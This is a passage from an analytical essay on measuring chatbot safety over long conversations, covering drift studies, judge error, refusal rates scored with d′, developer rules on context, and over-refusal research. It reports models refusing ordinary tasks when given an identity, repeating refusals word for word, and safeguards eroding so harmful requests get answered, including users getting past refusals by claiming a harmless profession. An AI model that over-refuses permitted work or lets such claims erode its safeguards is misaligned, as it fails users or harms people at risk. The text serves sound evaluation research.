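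In this theory, length matters less than what the conversation contains. Johnson and Huo asked GPT-2 questions about vaccines, hurting people and self-harm. According to Live Science, the replies to the same questions were acceptable when "Are vaccines bad?" came first and concerning when it came last. George Washington University's *The Hidden Tipping Point Inside AI Medical Advice* (2026) gives a different explanation, that a model's attention becomes overstretched, which would make length matter more than it does in the formula.

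The evidence comes from seven small open models in the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families. Homeland Security Newswire's *Simple Math Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Will Go Rogue* reports that the formula was right in 18 of 19 cases, while Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue* gives 19 of 21. Nautilus also counts cases in which the model never flipped, which may explain the difference. With so few cases, 18 of 19 is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 74%. The formula was scored only on whether a flip came immediately or later, which is much easier to predict than the exact turn.

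Wei Xing, an AI lecturer at the University of Sheffield, told Live Science that the approach was "like explaining a whole car by studying one spark plug". According to UA.News' *Physicists propose formula for detecting undesirable AI responses*, he also objected that the formula leaves out safety training, the main protection in modern chatbots. Johnson replied that the tested models work on the same principles as advanced ones. But GPT-2, Pythia and OPT were trained only to predict text, not to refuse requests, so the tests can't show how safety training weakens.

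Johnson and Huo couldn't test ChatGPT or Claude because outsiders can't see the vectors inside them. They note in their announcement that other people's tests of commercial chatbots found the patterns the formula suggests, but many other explanations would fit those patterns too. According to Nautilus, the formula also works less well when several answers compete or when the meaning depends on a negative, as in "the Earth is not flat". That could be a serious limit for crisis conversations, where a safe reply often mentions the danger to advise against it.

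### What bends a curve

A limited scale can make a steady decline in safety look as if it were slowing down. GPT-4o's risk score rose by 0.015 per turn and then by 0.009, but the score can't go above 3, so it had less room to rise in the second interval. In both intervals, it covered about 0.8% of the remaining distance to the maximum per turn. Floors have the same effect. GPT-4o's safety score had little room left to fall after reaching 0.31 at turn 50.

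Three measurements are too few to show the shape of the change. The scores at 0, 50 and 116 turns fit a gradual rise, but they also fit a jump at turn 51 or turn 110. The chatbot took the name Anima between turns 50 and 116, and a single event like that could account for all of the change. Testing every ten turns would have shown whether it did.

Judge errors can hide a decline or create one. The *DelusionEval* judge matched human labels 77.9% of the time. If it made mistakes equally often in both directions and at every length, a true failure rate of *f* would produce an observed rate of 0.779*f* + 0.221(1 − *f*). Observed rates of 30.0% and 41.1% would then mean true rates of about 14% and 34%, and the slope would be 5.7 percentage points per 100 messages instead of 3.2.

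The judge may also become less accurate as conversations get longer, since it read the same growing history as the tested model. If the extra text made it miss 16% of the protective replies it would otherwise have recognized, the measured failure rate would rise from 30.0% to 41.1% even if GPT-5.4's behavior stayed the same. Human raters could check this by scoring a sample of replies at each length.

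Long conversations are also not a random sample of all conversations, and the right-hand end of each *DelusionEval* curve is based on fewer, longer ones. For two of the 16 behaviors, no reply had 350 or more earlier messages.

Survival curves have a related problem because they assume that conversations that end early are like those that continue. If people leave when a chatbot starts to seem strange, the curve will make the chatbot look safer than it is.

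Mixing different models or users can even make the failure rate appear to fall when nothing has improved. Suppose half the conversations have a 20% chance of failure at every turn and the other half have a 1% chance. The combined rate is 10.5% at turn 1 but only 3.4% at turn 10, because most of the riskier conversations have already failed by then. The same effect could hide a real decline in safety within each group. The eight models in the marshmallow test failed at very different rates, which may explain much of the drop in their combined failure rate. Researchers can avoid this problem by estimating the per-turn rate separately for each model, and for each type of user where they have enough conversations.

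## When fewer refusals are justified

A chatbot may have good reason to refuse less as it learns more about a user, so a falling refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean a loss of safety. For example, if someone opens a conversation by asking what dose of a common sedative would be dangerous for a frail patient, the question is ambiguous. After forty messages about medication charts, night shifts and a trainee's mistake, the same question most likely comes from a nurse, and a refusal could put a patient at risk.

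A user's purpose can also justify fewer refusals. Someone who has spent an hour securing a company's server has an ordinary reason to ask how a certain attack works. Fiction can also make a request harmless, as when a novelist wants a villain's threatening letter to another character. But working instructions are just as usable when a character reads them aloud. Context should therefore count for less when the output is more dangerous.

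### Claims that are cheap to make

One objection is that anyone can claim to be a nurse or a novelist, and the chatbot can't check. Giving a harmless reason was often enough to get past a refusal in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's tests, and the Raines' lawyers allege that this also happened in one of Adam's exchanges.

How much a claim should count depends on how much more often honest people make it than dishonest ones. Suppose 1 in 100 people who ask the sedative question want to hurt someone. If honest and dishonest askers are equally likely to say they are nurses, the figure among those who say so is still 1 in 100. Now suppose that 20% of honest askers have already had a long, consistent conversation about hospital work, compared with 2% of dishonest ones. Among people with such a history, only about 1 in 1,000 want to hurt someone (0.01 × 0.02 ÷ (0.99 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.02)).

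Earlier turns can therefore be better evidence than a single sentence, because they take more effort to fake. But if long professional conversations reliably got people dangerous answers, more impostors would fake them, perhaps with another chatbot's help, and the evidence would lose its value. Even the 1 in 1,000 may be too many if the answer could kill many people.

### Telling trust from erosion

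If a model refuses less because it is using context well, it should refuse fewer harmless requests but just as many harmful ones. If its safeguards are weakening, it will refuse fewer harmful requests too. A test needs both kinds of request, and researchers have to label each one using the whole conversation, since the same question can be harmless in one conversation and harmful in another.

In the invented example below, a model receives harmful requests and borderline requests, which are harmless but sound alarming, in a short chat and in two different long chats. The last three rows assume 1,000 requests, 100 of them harmful.

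| | Short chat | Long chat A | Long chat B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 95% | 93% | 75% |
| Harmless borderline requests refused | 20% | 8% | 5% |
| Separation score, d′ | 2.49 | 2.88 | 2.32 |
| Overall refusal rate | 27.5% | 16.5% | 12.0% |
| Harmful requests answered | 5 | 7 | 25 |
| Harmless requests refused | 180 | 72 | 45 |

The overall refusal rate falls in both long chats, and would fall with any mix of requests, because both kinds of refusal became rarer. A study that reported only this rate would show a decline in A and a somewhat larger one in B, but would miss the difference between them.

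The separation score, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell a signal from noise. It treats the model as if it gave every request a danger score and refused those above a threshold. The scores of harmless requests form one bell curve and those of harmful requests another, and d′ is the distance between the two centers, measured in standard deviations. The formula is

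d′ = *z*(share of harmful requests refused) − *z*(share of harmless requests refused)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 95% becomes 1.645 and 20% becomes −0.842. For the three chats:

- Short chat: 1.645 − (−0.842) = 2.49
- Long chat A: 1.476 − (−1.405) = 2.88
- Long chat B: 0.674 − (−1.645) = 2.32

A score of 0 would mean that the model refused harmful and harmless requests equally often. The model tells them apart better in A than in the short chat, answering 2 more harmful requests but refusing 108 fewer harmless ones. In B, it answers 18 more harmful requests than in A and refuses only 27 fewer harmless ones, a much worse trade.

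B also shows why d′ isn't enough by itself. The refusal rate for harmful requests must not fall either. B's d′ is only slightly below the short chat's, but the model answers five times as many harmful requests, mostly because its threshold for refusing is higher. If the model had raised its threshold to the same point without losing any ability to separate harmful from harmless requests, it would have refused 3.5% of the harmless ones instead of 5%. A model that refused 60% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones would have a d′ of 2.58, better than the short chat's, but few people would call it safer.

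Small tests can't measure d′ precisely either. Researchers would need about 350 requests of each kind for the gap in d′ between the short chat and A to reach two standard errors, and about 1,800 for the gap between the short chat and B. But 100 harmful requests would be enough to detect a fall in refusals from 95% to 75%.

The *DailySafe* experiment comes close to applying this test to real models, because it changed one earlier user message so that the same final request became dangerous or safe. GPT-6 Sol did not go along with the plan in 82.8% of dangerous trials and 15.0% of safe ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.98. For Claude Opus 5.5, the rates were 96.7% and 26.7%, for a d′ of about 2.46. Claude was more cautious with harmless plans, but it also distinguished dangerous plans from safe ones better. To detect erosion, researchers would have to repeat the pairs at several conversation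 lengths.

Outsiders can't interpret a developer's attempt to make a model less cautious without knowing how often it refuses harmless requests and how often it refuses harmful ones. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats in response to user feedback. That model also did worse than its predecessor in OpenAI's simulated conversations about self-harm, though the two changes may be unrelated. The release note gives no rates, so it doesn't show whether the model had become better at recognizing harmless requests or less careful in general.

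### When earlier turns should raise caution

Context can also make an innocent question worrying. "How do I find a new home for my dog?" may be a sign that a user is preparing for death if they wrote twenty messages earlier that nobody would miss them. In May 2026, OpenAI cited this kind of shift in meaning as a reason to train ChatGPT on earlier context, and its safety summaries apply the same idea across conversations.

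Refusing to discuss the dog would protect nobody. A good reply would help with the question and also ask the person whether they are thinking about suicide. A refusal rate does not distinguish this reply from a careless one, because both count as compliance. If the answer to a request could be used for self-harm, the model should refuse to give the dangerous details, so a model that used context well would refuse more often late in some conversations than at the start.

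More context can also make a model raise alarms too readily. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, models that saw the whole history in one prompt recognized more real risks than models that saw each message alone (84.7% of replies against 65.3%) but also raised more false alarms (21.7% against 11.7%). The formula gives a d′ of about 1.58 without the history and 1.81 with it. The models apparently became a little better at distinguishing real risks from harmless cases and also more inclined to flag a crisis, though the samples were small and the full-history prompt told the models to consider the history.

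### What the developers' rules require

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI introduced a new version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version is organized around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection, "consider context carefully", explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer.

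According to Infobae's summary of the change, *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the model should use this evidence in proportion and respect the user's privacy and control. When it helps someone compare job offers, for example, it may assume that they still want the predictable hours they mentioned earlier, as long as it states the assumption and lets them correct it.

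Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* compares the new text with the previous version and reproduces several examples. In one, a user asks for chicken pad thai, and an old order confirmation shows that they have a severe peanut allergy. The model should mention the allergy and ask whether to add a note, rather than ignore the allergy or add the note without asking. In another, a user who once called themselves a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision and should get the same balanced account as anyone else.

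A third rule covers requests that contradict a user's earlier instructions. If someone has told the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake, the model should check with them and place the order only if they explicitly override the earlier instruction. Mowshowitz would let people bind themselves more firmly than that. The rule could also matter for safety in long chats. If a person recovering from an eating disorder asks at the start not to be given calorie counts, then asks for them two hundred messages later without mentioning that instruction, the model should presumably bring it up.

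These examples all involve harmless requests, so they are of little help with a dangerous question that the user justifies by claiming a profession. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI also acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the document, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

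Earlier updates address more directly the claims that a model shouldn't accept. In October 2025, OpenAI extended the section on self-harm to cover delusions and mania, and told models to acknowledge a person's feelings without reinforcing inaccurate ideas. In December 2025, it told them to refuse immersive roleplay with teenagers that involves self-harm, sexual content or violence, even when it is framed as fiction. An update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

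Claude usually can't tell who is writing, so Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026 version) suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message in a given context, then choosing the way of responding that would be best across all of them. Some tasks could cause so much harm that Claude should decline them even if only one sender in a million would misuse them, but it can help with some low-harm tasks even if most senders have bad intentions. Good evidence that a user is a doctor justifies more openness about maximum doses, though people also pose as doctors to get around safeguards. A user who reveals an intention to hurt someone can lose help that Claude would otherwise give.

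This exercise also applies to long conversations. Many kinds of people might send the sedative question by itself, but far fewer would send it after forty messages about night shifts, and each consistent detail narrows the group further. Earlier messages that express despair also narrow the group, but toward people who are more likely to be at risk. Affection and familiarity shouldn't change the answer, because they are almost no evidence of what the person will do with it.

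Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of rules for action and the constitution as more concerned with character and virtue. Rules are easier for outsiders to test than a general standard of good judgment, because testers first have to agree on what good judgment would have been in each conversation.

### Context that makes models refuse too much

Irrelevant information can cause over-refusal. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 open models on simple tasks, with and without a sentence assigning the model an identity such as Black, Muslim or able-bodied. The identity never made the task dangerous, so every refusal was unnecessary. The table shows how often five of the models refused one of the tasks, rating how offensive a text was.

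| Model | No identity | With an identity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 75.0% | 87.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.4% | 23.5% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | under 0.1% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0% | 0% |

Refusal rates also varied with the identity, from about 4% for an able-bodied person to nearly 15% for a Black person, averaged over models and tasks. Newer Llama and Qwen models almost never refused, but Gemma 2 refused more than the first Gemma models. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that the choice of model and task matters more than the identity, and that earlier work overestimated the identity's effect.

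These tests used single prompts on models that are now old, and an assigned identity isn't the same as a user's account of their work. Still, the result shows that a model can react to a sensitive word in the context rather than to what the context implies. Long conversations contain more such words. A nurse's chat may mention overdoses, deaths and restraints, so a model that only counted alarming terms would become more likely to refuse, even though the context gives good reason to trust the user.

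An unnecessary refusal early in a conversation could also lead to more later. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, earlier refusals made models less willing to answer ambiguous cybersecurity questions, although the refusals revealed nothing about the user. Jordan's warm-up questions made models more reluctant too, without giving them any reason for suspicion.

A direct test would put the same borderline request after three conversations of equal length: one that makes a legitimate purpose likely, one that is irrelevant, and one that suggests danger. A model that uses context well should refuse least often after the first and most often after the last. If a model refuses equally often after all three but less often than in a new chat, length or familiarity has made it less cautious.

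### Refusals repeated word for word

A model can refuse consistently and still handle a conversation badly. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in conversations with simulated users who were excusing bad behavior or provoking the chatbot. One recurring failure was "refusal looping". In one example, a user asks why they should care about theft when the store has insurance. The chatbot replies that it can't encourage illegal behavior, and when the user objects that nobody is hurt, it repeats the same sentence.

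Deng and colleagues argue that such repetition does not remove the risk and ends in an "interactional dead end", where the user escalates or stops talking while the chatbot's position stays the same. They recommend that a refusal acknowledge what the user has said, explain why the limit matters in this case and offer a next step. The chatbot would still decline on every turn, so a refusal rate can't distinguish this approach from repetition. Software that detects refusals by their opening words, like that used by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, would give the repetitive chatbot a perfect score.

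The experiment doesn't establish that repetition drove users away, because the simulated users followed a script. In the last fifth of each conversation, the software prompted them to restate their position with fatigue or moral disengagement, whatever the chatbot had written. To test the claim, researchers would have to give the same users a repeated refusal and a reworded one, and let them react freely.

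The wider results are also hard to interpret. Across 2,980 conversations, emotional escalation raised the share of conversations with at least one breakdown from 64.4% to 76.9% for GPT-4o and from 78.9% to 90.9% for Llama 3 8B. But "breakdown" covered everything from contradictory advice to shallow sympathy. With escalation, 93.2% of conversations on harmless subjects contained one, a slightly higher share than for conversations about serious crimes. The models were also old, and GPT-4o, the strongest, repeated its own wording least.

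### Do repeated referrals help?

Deng and colleagues also counted some stock referrals as failures. When an angry user called other people weak, the chatbot told the user to consult a doctor. When another user blamed bad pills for their actions, it told them to seek medical help. In both cases the chatbot ignored what the user had said, though the advice in the second case may have been sound.

Deng and colleagues cite research in which cautious refusals frustrated users or lowered their satisfaction when they did not fit the context. That research concerned chatbot users in general, but people in crisis might react to repeated referrals the same way. The closest evidence from people in distress is the interviews cited by Zuromski and colleagues, in which some adults found a chatbot's referral distressing. Those interviews don't show whether a fifth referral affects people differently from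 a first, and they may leave out people whom a referral helped.

Counts of referrals don't settle the question either. OpenAI counts many referrals in Adam Raine's chats, and they did not prevent his death, but that doesn't show whether fewer would have been worse or a different kind would have been better. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* measures whether a chatbot persists after a user says no, but its users were scripted, so it can't show whether persisting helps real users.

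Annoyance is also a poor measure of harm. One person may resent being asked about a crisis line for the third time but call it the next day, while another may politely accept the number and never use it. A user's decision to end the conversation is hard to interpret too, because they may have left to phone a friend or given up on being heard.

A trial could give everyone an adequate first referral and then vary only what the chatbot does if the person doesn't take it up. The chatbot would repeat the same phone number to one group, ask a second what made calling difficult, and offer to connect a third directly to a counselor. Researchers would record whether people reached human help, how they were doing the next day, and whether they found the chatbot irritating. A clinician would need to be on call throughout, which would make the trial much more expensive than another study with simulated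 users.
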